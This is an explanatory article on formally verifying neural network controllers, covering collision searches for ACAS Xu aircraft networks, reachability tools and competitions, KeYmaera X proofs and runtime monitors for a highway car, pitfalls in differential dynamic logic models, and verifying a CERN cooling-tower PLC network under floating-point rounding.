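Bak and Tran first tried a coarse grid with spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. That gave 4 pieces for position, 11 for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the advisory and 2 for the vertical situation, which make 1,267,200 combinations. The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and when they replayed such paths with the original networks, the aircraft still collided. They describe four collisions in detail, two from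 this first attempt and two from later searches with restricted speeds.

| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | Heights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | same | The drone began a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, and still collided |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | same | The drone turned back into the path of an intruder approaching from behind |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | converging | The drone kept turning right during the last seconds |
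| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | same | The advisory jumped from weak left to strong right late in the encounter |

The second collision is the most troubling because the drone was already clear of the intruder's path. The published starting state implies that the intruder would have passed about 4,250 feet away if the drone had flown straight on. Instead, once the intruder was within about 54,500 feet, the networks commanded right turns every second until the drone had turned by 88.5 degrees. The two aircraft ended up 254 feet apart.

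Bak and Tran suspect that the way the network receives its inputs contributed to the fourth collision. The angle to the intruder runs from −π to π, and both values mean "directly behind". When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the relative position of the two aircraft has barely changed. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right at the same step as this jump. A check of single advisories on one side of the line would be unlikely to reveal such a fault.

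### Blaming the logic

The developers simulated the networks with sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 10⁻⁴. Bak and Tran point out that one cannot tell from such a figure whether a given collision came from the uncertainty or from the system itself. If a noisy simulation ends in a crash, the network may have made a bad decision, or a good one based on a wrong distance. With perfect sensors and manoeuvres, only the first explanation is left, so an engineer knows to change the network rather than the radar.

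The other possible cause is physical: a slow drone may be unable to escape a fast intruder, whatever its controller does. Bak and Tran lean towards this kind of explanation for the first collision, in which the drone turned as soon as it could. They suggest extending the networks' range so that the turn can begin earlier, or adding an explicit "do not turn" advisory.

But the published trajectory suggests that the drone had enough time. At 140 feet per second, a strong turn follows a circle with a radius of about 2,700 feet. When the networks issued their first turn advisory, the drone was still more than 6,000 feet from the intruder's line of flight. A sustained strong turn to either side would have kept it at least 2,500 feet from that line. The weak right turn follows a circle twice as large, and it carried the drone across the line just as the intruder arrived. Turning earlier might have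 helped, but a stronger turn at the same moment would have helped too, so the control logic seems to be at fault in this collision as well.

A collision that can occur under ideal conditions can also occur in more realistic models, because they include the ideal conditions. A model that allows sensor errors of up to 100 feet also allows an error of zero, and one that allows intruders to turn also allows them to fly straight. A proof of safety under ideal conditions does not establish safety in these models, because it does not cover the cases they add.

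Such a collision cannot be used to estimate risk. In two of the four examples, an aircraft flying at 1,100 feet per second or more meets a drone flying at less than 150, and few real encounters will be like that. Collision avoidance systems are also usually judged by how much they reduce the total number of near collisions. Bak and Tran observe that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it. The second collision is one of these, and regulators, rather than a verifier, would have to decide whether such cases are acceptable in exchange for a lower total.

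### How many collisions simulation finds

Bak and Tran also simulated encounters under their own ideal assumptions, drawing starting states uniformly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical situation. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, about one in 88,000 encounters. With shrinking vertical separation, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters. Collisions are rarer in the second situation partly because the aircraft have to meet horizontally at the moment their vertical separation runs out.

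So simulation can also show that the networks are unsafe, at least at equal height, but it mostly finds collisions between a slow drone and a fast intruder. In the simulated collisions at equal height, the drone's average speed was 133 feet per second and the intruder's was 998. The fastest drone in any of these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at equal height with the drone flying at 882. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the fastest drone in a simulated collision flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964. An engineer who had seen only the simulations might have concluded that drones flying faster than 500 feet per second were safe.

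### A proof for fast drones

Since many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They refined the grid to 250 feet and 50 feet per second, which gave about 3.7 million pieces. This time the search found no path to a collision and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The slowest piece took 63 seconds.

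The rounded system was unsafe at speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and after further refinement Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not lead to a proof, because the search still found real collisions, including the one with an intruder at 390 feet per second.

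The successful proof covers only the rounded controller, so it applies to an aircraft only if engineers also install the rounding step on board. Bak and Tran recommend doing so, though they expect it to make performance slightly worse. The original table took up too much memory, but a rounded network behaves like a table without being stored as one.

The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. If a drone and an intruder fly head-on at 1,000 feet per second each, they cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone in half a second, which could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say their analysis could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states somewhat, but they did not do this. The proof could therefore miss a collision between checks, but this does not invalidate any collision found at a check.

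Even a complete proof for this speed range would have limited practical use, because 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h) is faster than airliners normally cruise. All the results also concern an early prototype of the networks, not the collision avoidance system that the designers later standardised.

The method can also prove safety at lower speeds when both speeds are fixed. Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier used 227 hours of processor time to analyse Horizontal CAS, a similar system with smaller networks, for a drone at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most a little over two processor hours. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Julian and Kochenderfer's method can also account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot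 delay.

### Forwards from the start

Clavière and colleagues had already analysed some of the same networks in the opposite direction. They fixed the drone's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, kept both aircraft at the same height, and started each encounter when the intruder came within 8,000 feet. They tried to prove that no collision happens in the next 20 seconds.

The method represents a set of states by the current advisory and a box, which consists of one interval for each variable. For every second of the encounter, it computes a box containing every position the aircraft can reach during that second, including those between two decisions, and checks whether this box touches the collision zone. It then passes the box through the network, using interval methods like those for single advisories, to get a list of the advisories the network might issue. Each advisory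 on the list starts a new branch with its own box.

The boxes grow faster than the true set of states, partly because of their shape. When the drone turns by 3 degrees, the region that contains the intruder rotates by 3 degrees relative to the drone. An upright square has to be about 5% wider than a square tilted by 3 degrees to enclose it. If the method draws a new upright box every second during a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, the box is 2.7 times as wide after 20 seconds, even though the true region has only rotated. Clavière and colleagues reduce a related error by dividing each second into ten shorter steps, so each box covers less of a curved path.

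Branching adds to the growth. With five possible advisories per second, there could be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, branches after 20 seconds. To prevent this, the method keeps at most five boxes. Whenever there are more, it merges the two closest boxes that have the same advisory. Merging a box that covers 0 to 100 feet in both directions with one that covers 300 to 400 feet produces a box that covers 0 to 400 feet, which has eight times the combined area of the original two. Most of the new box contains states that the system cannot reach.

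The errors also compound. A larger box gives looser bounds on the network's scores, so more advisories appear possible, and the extra advisories lead to more boxes and more merging. This is why forward methods work best on small starting sets. Clavière and colleagues had to divide their starting set anyway. The starting positions form a circle around the drone, so a single box containing them all would also contain the drone and begin with a collision. They used 198,764 small boxes and split each one that failed into eight parts, repeating the split at most once for parts that still failed.

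After about 12 days of computing, the method had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. It does not show whether any of the remaining 9.7% lead to real collisions, whereas the backward search produces paths that engineers can replay with the original networks. But its proof covers the original networks in continuous time, which is stronger than a proof for a rounded system that checks for collisions once a second.

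An incomplete proof can still be useful. Clavière and colleagues suggest that the drone could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state the proof doesn't cover. Their map of the starting states also shows that they could prove only about 75% of the cases in which the intruder approached from ahead and to one side, compared with 85 to 100% elsewhere. The networks may be weaker in those encounters, or the boxes may grow faster.

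### Combining the directions

Backward analysis is easier for the two aircraft than for most other systems, because their motion is linear between decisions and the state has few enough dimensions to run the network on every cell. In general, an algorithm has to work out which inputs of a network could have produced a given output, and the motion is often nonlinear. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore use backward analysis only for the last few steps before a possible accident.

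FABRIC divides the period to be checked into two parts. It computes sets of states forward from the starting states for the first part and backward from the unsafe states for the second. The system is safe if the forward sets never touch the unsafe states and the last forward set does not overlap any backward set. The proof remains valid even if the computed sets are larger than the true ones. Splitting the period gives the forward sets fewer steps in which to grow.

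Proving that a system reaches its goal requires a different kind of backward set from proving that it is safe. A safety proof needs a set that contains every state from which an accident might happen, though it may contain other states too. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the set must contain only states from which it is certain to do so, but it may leave some of those states out. FABRIC computes the two kinds of set separately, so a full check takes two runs, while forward analysis can check both requirements in one.

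Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on three standard problems, each with a small, a medium and a large network. In a model of a car with 50 time steps, of which only the last three were computed backward, the safety proof for the large network took 409 seconds, compared with 2,928 for forward analysis. For the two smaller networks, the proof was about 4.5 times as fast. When the times for both runs are combined, the speedup for the three networks falls to between 2.2 and 3.7. On the easiest problem, a cart on a spring, FABRIC took about three times as long as forward analysis for the safety proof and about five times as long for the proof that the system reaches its goal. On the third problem, controlling an aircraft's attitude, FABRIC helped with the safety proof but took up to twice as long overall.

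### Branch and bound for the whole loop

CLIPPER, the program that Akinwande and colleagues present in *Closing the Loop*, reduces errors in another way. It chains the network and the equations of motion over all time steps into one large computation, so it can apply the bounding and splitting methods that have worked well for single networks.

The main advantage is that CLIPPER can keep track of how variables depend on each other. A box that puts the distance between 100 and 200 feet and the speed between 10 and 20 cannot show that, say, only the faster aircraft are close. CLIPPER can preserve some of this information by expressing the bounds at each step as linear functions of the starting state. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into pieces, both at the start and partway through a run if needed. In a test on two problems, splitting at both points produced final sets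 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, with the same number of pieces.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other programs on 12 test cases. In four of the cases the requirement does not hold, and the task was only to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER did this for all four and proved the requirement in six of the remaining eight. CORA, the best of the other programs, completed eight of the 12 cases. For a car that has to keep its distance from a braking car ahead, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds to compute 50 time steps, while the other programs that succeeded took between 10 and 111 seconds.

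None of the programs could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with four, so the number of variables alone does not determine the difficulty. CLIPPER still reports its results as boxes aligned with the axes, which grow when the true set rotates. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the car model from the FABRIC tests, while CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, took 13. Like the proof by Bak and Tran, the comparison covers only separate instants and not the time between them.

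### ARCH-COMP

The 12 test cases come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification programs whose category for neural network controllers is the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the seventh edition of that category, in which five programs took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The 12 benchmarks were the same as the year before, and the organisers noted only that CORA and NNV were slightly faster on selected problems. The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the participants.

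One of the benchmarks is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells the pilot how fast to climb or descend. It chooses among nine advisories every second and has to keep the aircraft from coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The FABRIC and CLIPPER evaluations include neither VerticalCAS nor ACAS Xu, so their progress on cars and carts may not carry over to a controller that switches between networks.

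The competition also shows that results can depend on small modelling choices. In the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. The version of immrax in the competition cannot represent this, so it models the controller as reacting continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that its results differed from the other programs' on two benchmarks, a pendulum and the attitude control problem. The programs were verifying slightly different systems, although all the components work perfectly in both.

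The starting sets are strikingly small. In the braking-car benchmark, the follower's initial speed varies by less than 1%, and the programs have to cover only the next five seconds. Bak and Tran searched the full range of speeds and directions the networks were designed for, which was possible only because the system has few variables and simple motion. For most other controllers, a reachability proof covers a narrow set of starting states and a short time, and extending it to unlimited time requires an invariant.

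## A highway car: a proof with no time limit

Mitsch objects in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that reachability proofs support no conclusions about a flight of several hours, because in practice they cover seconds at most. An invariant removes the time limit because the proof only has to examine a single step from any state in which the invariant holds.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this idea to a challenge set for the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods, in which a neural network must drive a car along a highway without ever hitting the cars around it. The paper proves that a set of driving rules prevents collisions on trips of any length, but both networks it checked broke those rules.

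### Proving a set of allowed actions

Mitsch notes that putting a whole network into such a proof usually makes the proof infeasible. Researchers therefore begin with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions a controller may take in each state. *CESAR* (2023) gives the example of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The envelope always allows braking but allows acceleration only if enough track is left. The controller can choose among the allowed actions, for instance to save energy, and a single proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

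Prebet and colleagues explain the method with a deliberately unrealistic car that can set its velocity v directly. Its position p must stay above zero, and it sets a new velocity at least every T seconds. The envelope allows any velocity for which p + T·v > 0. With T = 0.5 s and p = 10 m, the car may choose any velocity above −20 m/s.

They state the safety claim in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion:

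T > 0 and p > 0 → [ ( v := any value; test p + T·v > 0; p′ = v for at most T seconds )* ] p > 0

The star means that the program in round brackets can repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean that the condition after them holds at the end of every possible run. The differential equation p′ = v describes the motion. The test discards every run that fails it, so the controller is limited to the allowed velocities.

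*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) notes that the proof needs an invariant that also implies safety. Here p > 0 is enough. Between two decisions the car moves steadily from p towards p + T·v, and since both are positive, so is every position in between. This argument doesn't depend on how many rounds came before, so no approximation errors build up. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of such proofs, though the user usually has to supply the invariant.

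### From the envelope to the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to transfer the guarantee from an envelope to a particular network:

1. Engineers prove in differential dynamic logic that the envelope preserves an invariant that rules out collisions.
2. A program derives a formula from the envelope, called the monitor, which is true only if the envelope allows the chosen action in the present state. For the simple car, it is p + T·v > 0.
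3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action makes the monitor false.
4. If no such state exists, the network takes only allowed actions wherever the invariant holds. It therefore preserves the invariant, and by induction the system stays safe forever.

Suppose T = 0.5 s and a network for the simple car outputs v = −p. The monitor becomes p − 0.5·p > 0, which is true for every positive p, so this network is safe. A network that outputs v = −3p fails, since p − 1.5·p is negative. From p = 1, it would take the car to −0.5.

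The third step is an open-loop check. It doesn't need the equations of motion, which were already used in the first step, much as they were in the vancomycin proof.

Most network verifiers can't be applied directly, because they accept only linear conditions and braking distances involve the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. This approximation may produce false counterexamples, so they check each counterexample exactly. They run these checks within regions small enough to fix the state of every ReLU unit, so the exact solver handles only a few input variables instead of the whole network. The method is sound and complete for networks of ReLU units.

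Teuber and colleagues tested it on VerticalCAS, the aircraft system among the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Each of its networks has 270 ReLU units and handles one previous advisory. They checked eight of the networks for an intruder in level flight, excluding "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" proof needed the exact check because the straight-line approximation alone had produced false counterexamples. The other six networks failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, a network issued a descend advisory to a climbing pilot, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

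These two proofs don't show that VerticalCAS as a whole is safe, because it switches to another network whenever the advisory changes. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples for the same two networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

### The rules for the highway

The highway model has two cars of length L in a single lane. The car in front may change its acceleration at any moment. The network's car makes a decision at least once every T seconds. When it brakes, it slows by at least b, while neither car can brake harder than c. With v for the speed of the rear car and w for that of the front car, the main part of the invariant is

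x_front + w²/(2c) > x_rear + v²/(2b) + L.

The left side is where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as possible. The right side is where the rear car would stop with its weakest guaranteed braking, plus the length of a car. The cars must also be at least L apart now.

The rear car preserves this condition by braking at b or more. The point by which it can stop then never moves forwards, and the front car's earliest stopping point never moves backwards because that car can't brake harder than c. Any other action uses up some of the distance before the next decision, so the envelope allows it only if enough distance will remain. If the rear car keeps its speed or accelerates, the required distance is the one given by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formula, plus L.

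Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with L = 5 m, T = 1 s, b = 4 m/s² and c = 5 m/s². The invariant requires their positions to be more than 5 + 50 − 40 = 15 m apart. At that distance the rear car may only brake. It may keep its speed if the distance is more than 35 m, and accelerate at 4 m/s² if it is more than 59 m.

KeYmaera X checked the main proof for a following car in about 15 seconds and 21,000 steps. Prebet and colleagues also proved the case in which the network's car is in front and must be able to accelerate away from a car behind it. They checked the networks only as followers.

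### Fifteen thousand regions of bad decisions

The networks supplied with the challenge had different controls from those in its written specification. Their "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s instead of applying the brakes. If the car was moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car still sped up. Because a proof about the specification couldn't apply to such a car, Prebet and colleagues trained their own network in the same simulator, with three actions that directly brake, keep the speed or accelerate.

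The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions where the invariant holds but the network takes a forbidden action. In this model, the car can start in any state that satisfies the invariant, so these regions are reachable.

A forbidden action will lead to a crash if the front car brakes as hard as it can and the network's car then reacts as late and brakes as weakly as the model permits, but it may not otherwise. Prebet and colleagues ran the simulator from states in these regions and observed 538 crashes with the front car's default behaviour. Braking would have avoided all of them. When they made the front car brake hard, they observed 3,593 crashes.

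They attribute the network's mistakes to the simulator. Its front cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn from emergencies. The simulator also always gives the network's car full braking power, although the specification allows less, and it probably draws its starting states from a small part of the allowed range. The network performed flawlessly in this simulator but crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the front car braked hard and the network's own brakes delivered only the guaranteed minimum.

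### A second network and a monitor

Prebet and colleagues then changed the training. They drew 80% of the starting states from the invariant and gave each car a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at every decision. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units and assumed that the brakes always deliver exactly 5 m/s².

| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
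| Cars considered by the verifier | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time to list all counterexample regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, default front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The retrained network passed all 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found more than 11,000 regions in which the network takes a forbidden action. The two checks used different numbers of cars and different assumptions about the brakes, so the higher crash counts aren't evidence that retraining made the network worse.

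Some of the new crashes seemed to contradict the proof because the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop. This happened in 181 cases with the default front car and 40 with a braking one. The cause was the simulator, which approximates continuous motion in short steps. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed when it made an emergency stop, but in almost all cases the network's own action still led to a crash.

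So Prebet and colleagues proved that the envelope is safe, but did not prove that either network is. The envelope can still protect a car with a faulty network if a program checks every action while the car is driving. The team tried two versions of this with the original network. One replaces each forbidden action with braking. The other picks the allowed action that the network rates highest, which lets the car keep its speed more often. Both reduced the crashes behind a braking car from 996 in 1,000 runs to none, and the average score for driving performance rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

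With such a monitor, safety depends on the monitor rather than on what the network has learned. For their tests, Prebet and colleagues used a simple Python version, which lacks the guarantees of an existing verified tool chain that translates the proved rules into machine code. The monitor also needs correct positions and speeds, since the model includes no measurement errors.

### When "working" means a range

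T, b, c and L are symbols in the theorem, so one proof covers every positive reaction time and every pair of braking limits with b no greater than c. The reaction time and the braking force may also vary during a trip. In the example above, the brakes can deliver 4.2 m/s² on one stop and 4.9 on the next, and the computer can take 0.3 seconds for one decision and 0.9 for the next, and both are still working as intended.

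A wider range makes the rules stricter. If the engineers could guarantee 5 m/s² instead of 4, the car could keep its speed at distances above 25 m instead of 35. The range also makes the network's task harder, so Prebet and colleagues replaced it with a single value when they retrained the network. Even if the retrained network had passed, the result would not have covered a car whose brakes deliver 4.9 m/s².

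The theorem has the form "if these limits hold, no collision happens", so nothing follows from it outside the range. Suppose the cars in the example are just over 15 m apart when the front car brakes at 5 m/s². The network's car responds at once, but its worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s². The cars collide after about 3.2 seconds, at a relative speed of 6.3 m/s. If the front car had not braked, the same worn brakes might have caused no harm. The theorem gives no way to distinguish these cases or measure how much danger a small departure from the range creates.

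In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) proved the safety of five versions of a controller that brakes whenever the main driving software requests an unsafe acceleration. Their model makes some assumptions that are harder to notice than a limit on the brakes. It assumes that the car never rolls backwards, so the guarantee doesn't hold on steep, slippery roads where it might. It also assumes that the car carries out each acceleration request exactly, which they concede real cars often fail to do. They turn the assumptions into requirements for other parts of the car. For instance, the software that decides where the car has to stop must always choose a point that leaves the car enough room to brake.

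A monitor can check some assumptions during the trip. Mitsch describes monitors that compare the observed motion with the model and switch to a safe fallback when the two disagree. In the highway study, the simulator deviated from the model so often that a full check would have disabled the network's protection in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the car was still within the invariant.

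### Proofs that pass a bad controller

A test in differential dynamic logic discards the runs that fail it, so a carelessly written model can discard exactly the runs in which the controller makes a mistake. Selvaraj and colleagues found such a case when they tried to make their safety controller less cautious. Before approving a requested acceleration, the controller computed how far the car would travel until the next decision and what distance it would then need to stop.

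Suppose a car is 0.3 m from a stop line and moving at 2 m/s, and the driving software requests braking at 4 m/s². The next decision comes in one second, and full braking is 8 m/s². The controller approves the request because its formula gives a distance of 2 − 2 + (−2)²/16 = 0.25 m. But at the requested braking, the car needs 2²/8 = 0.5 m to stop, so it crosses the line. The formula is wrong because it lets the car stop after half a second and then reverse.

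KeYmaera X can't prove this formula safe if the model includes every moment up to the next decision. It can if a test keeps only the runs that last the full second, but that test discards the run in which the car crosses the line. In that run the car stops before the second is up, and the run ends there because the model doesn't allow the car to reverse. Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the formula by treating a car that stops before the next decision as a separate case.

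*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two more general errors. In its main example, a car has to stop before an obstacle. The model assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to brake, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The faulty controller checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle before the next decision, and ignores the distance the car will then need to stop.

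The car starts at rest, 1 m from the obstacle, and the next decision comes in one second. The software requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². The controller approves the request because, even at the maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would travel only 1 m in that time. After one second, the car has travelled 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It is 0.1 m from the obstacle but needs 0.54 m to stop at the assumed braking rate of 3 m/s².

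In reality, the car would crash. But the model applies the assumption again at the start of the next round, which discards every run in which the obstacle is less than 0.54 m away and leaves only those in which the obstacle has moved. KeYmaera X therefore proves that the car never passes the obstacle, using the invariant that it has not passed it yet. The proof is logically valid, but it depends on the obstacle always moving out of the car's way.

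The remedy is to require a stronger invariant. Engineers list the behaviours that must remain possible in the surroundings, such as the obstacle staying where it is. They then prove that the model permits each of these behaviours in every state that satisfies the invariant. In the example, "the car has not passed the obstacle" fails this check because it includes states in which the obstacle has to move. A natural replacement is "the car can still stop before the obstacle". The faulty controller doesn't preserve this invariant, so the false proof fails. A correct controller also accounts for the braking distance after the next decision. It would require 1.67 m to approve the request, so it would reject it at 1 m.

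The highway model appears to avoid this error. It assumes that a crash is avoidable at the start of the trip, but the proof has to show that this remains true afterwards. The front car can brake fully in any state. For the check of the retrained network with up to five cars, however, Prebet and colleagues added the assumption that each car further ahead is faster than the one behind it. They did this so that the car directly in front could always avoid a crash of its own. Otherwise, that car might hit another and stop much more abruptly than its brakes allow.

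The second error Selvaraj and colleagues describe is to assume so much that the safety controller has nothing left to do. They also assume that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its current braking distance before the next decision. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car can't reach it in one step whatever the safety controller does, and the same faulty controller passes again. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no run satisfies them and any safety claim is true.

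Proving that at least one safe run exists would detect a contradiction, but it would not detect an invariant that holds even without the controller. Selvaraj and colleagues instead remove the controller from the model and try to prove that the invariant can then fail. If the invariant can't fail, the original proof gives no evidence about the controller. With the stronger invariant, their corrected model passes both this check and the one for moving obstacles.

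Monitoring the assumptions during the trip would not make up for either error. In the obstacle example, the monitor would detect a violation only when the car was 0.1 m from the obstacle, after the controller had made its mistake. With the excessive assumption about the driving software, the monitor might make the car brake when there was no danger.

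## A cooling tower at CERN: from the mathematical network to the running program

The highway proof, like nearly all the proofs described so far, treats the network as a function of real numbers. But a car or a plant runs a program that stores each number with a limited number of digits. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) tried to verify such a program for a cooling tower of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva.

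### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hot water enters the tower at the top and outside air at the bottom. The controller chooses among three modes. In ventilation mode, nozzles spray the water downwards and a fan drives air through it. In showering mode, the fan is off and the air rises by itself. In bypass mode, the water skips the nozzles. The controller also sets the fan speed, and it has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible.

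Model predictive control is a standard method for such tasks. At every step, it uses a model of the tower to predict the effects of different commands, and picks the cheapest ones that satisfy all the limits. This search can exceed the memory and computing power of a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. The engineers therefore trained a network to imitate the predictive controller, much as the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table too large for the aircraft.

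The network takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight units each. It computes a fan speed and a score for each mode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe it as a preliminary version that would not go into production.

### Six questions and three tools

PLCverif, the first of their tools, translates the PLC program itself into C and passes it to CBMC, a program checker that examines every possible run up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. The second, Z3, is a general-purpose solver for logical formulas. The third, nnenum, is a specialised network verifier, and the team had to adapt the network to it. They copied the weights by hand into another format, and split the network in two because nnenum accepts only one output. They also left out the softmax, a final step that uses exponentials to turn the scores for the modes into positive numbers that add up to 1.

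The table gives the time each tool took. In the first two rows, it is the average over the modes or speed ranges.

| Question | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Did such an input exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network choose each mode? | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s | yes |
| Can the fan speed lie in each of four ranges? | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s | yes |
| Can the fan leave its permitted range (60 to 100%) in ventilation mode? | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | cannot check | yes |
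| Can the network leave ventilation mode when all temperatures rise? | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s | yes |
| Can the softmax produce a negative number? | 11 s | cannot check | cannot check | no |
| Can a slight change in the inputs change the mode? | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | cannot check | yes |

A "yes" in the first two rows is desirable, because a mode that no input can trigger would suggest a design error. In the third and fourth rows, a "yes" means that the network behaves incorrectly. In the last row, a "yes" is unavoidable, because any network that chooses between modes has borders between them. The inputs that the tools found show engineers where those borders are.

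Only the softmax question ended in a proof. The result is trivial in exact arithmetic, because exponentials are always positive, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wanted to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for its format. Their check may be too weak for this, because in standard floating-point arithmetic a positive number that overflows becomes infinity, which is still positive.

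The paper's printed formulas also contain mistakes that no verifier would catch. The fan-speed formula is missing a "not", so it requires the fan to be outside its permitted range at all times. Ventilation is mode 0 in this formula but mode 2 in the one for rising temperatures. These may be misprints, since the team replayed a counterexample to the fan-speed property in a PLC simulator and confirmed that the problem was real.

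Running the network on every possible input was a simpler way to get the answers. The program reads each temperature to one decimal place and within a limited range, so there are only 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 possible inputs. A single pass through them took 288 seconds and answered every question. With one more decimal place on each temperature, it would take more than three days.

None of the six checks includes the physics of the tower, and the study left closed-loop verification to future work. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, does not yet cover neural networks in safety systems.

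### Which network the tools checked

On some questions nnenum needed less than a second where PLCverif needed more than an hour, but nnenum checked a different version of the network, which had no softmax and used different number types from the PLC. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif until it becomes too slow, then a network verifier, and checking the results in a simulator. A simulator can confirm a counterexample but not a proof about all inputs.

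The exhaustive test had a similar weakness because it ran in Python, again with number types that differ from the PLC's. The study's data record, TU Wien's *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023), contains the test code and the original PLC program. Running the same 273,921 inputs on the PLC itself would remove the difference. Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions only runs the network once for each grid cell, and it could avoid a similar difference by doing so in the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer.

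### How rounding can flip a decision

A computer stores a floating-point number as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After each operation, it rounds the result to a number it can store. The rounding errors depend on the order of the operations.

Imagine a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits. Its network turns the fan on if the following sum is above 0.5:

100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100

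The exact sum is 0.8, so the fan should run. Working from left to right, the computer gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again, and subtracting 100 leaves 0, so the fan stays off. If the computer adds the two small terms first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101, and finally 1, so the fan runs.

Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. Rounding can also change sums of small terms. With 64-bit numbers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A rule that runs the fan when the sum is above 0.6 would run it in the first case but not in the second.

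A simple program on one processor core normally adds numbers in a fixed order. Graphics processors and optimised libraries split a long sum into parts and compute them at the same time. The order can then depend on the hardware, the library and the number of inputs in a batch, and may vary from run to run.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the network can produce on the computer that runs it. A practically sound verifier has to account for that computer's number format and for every order of operations it might use.

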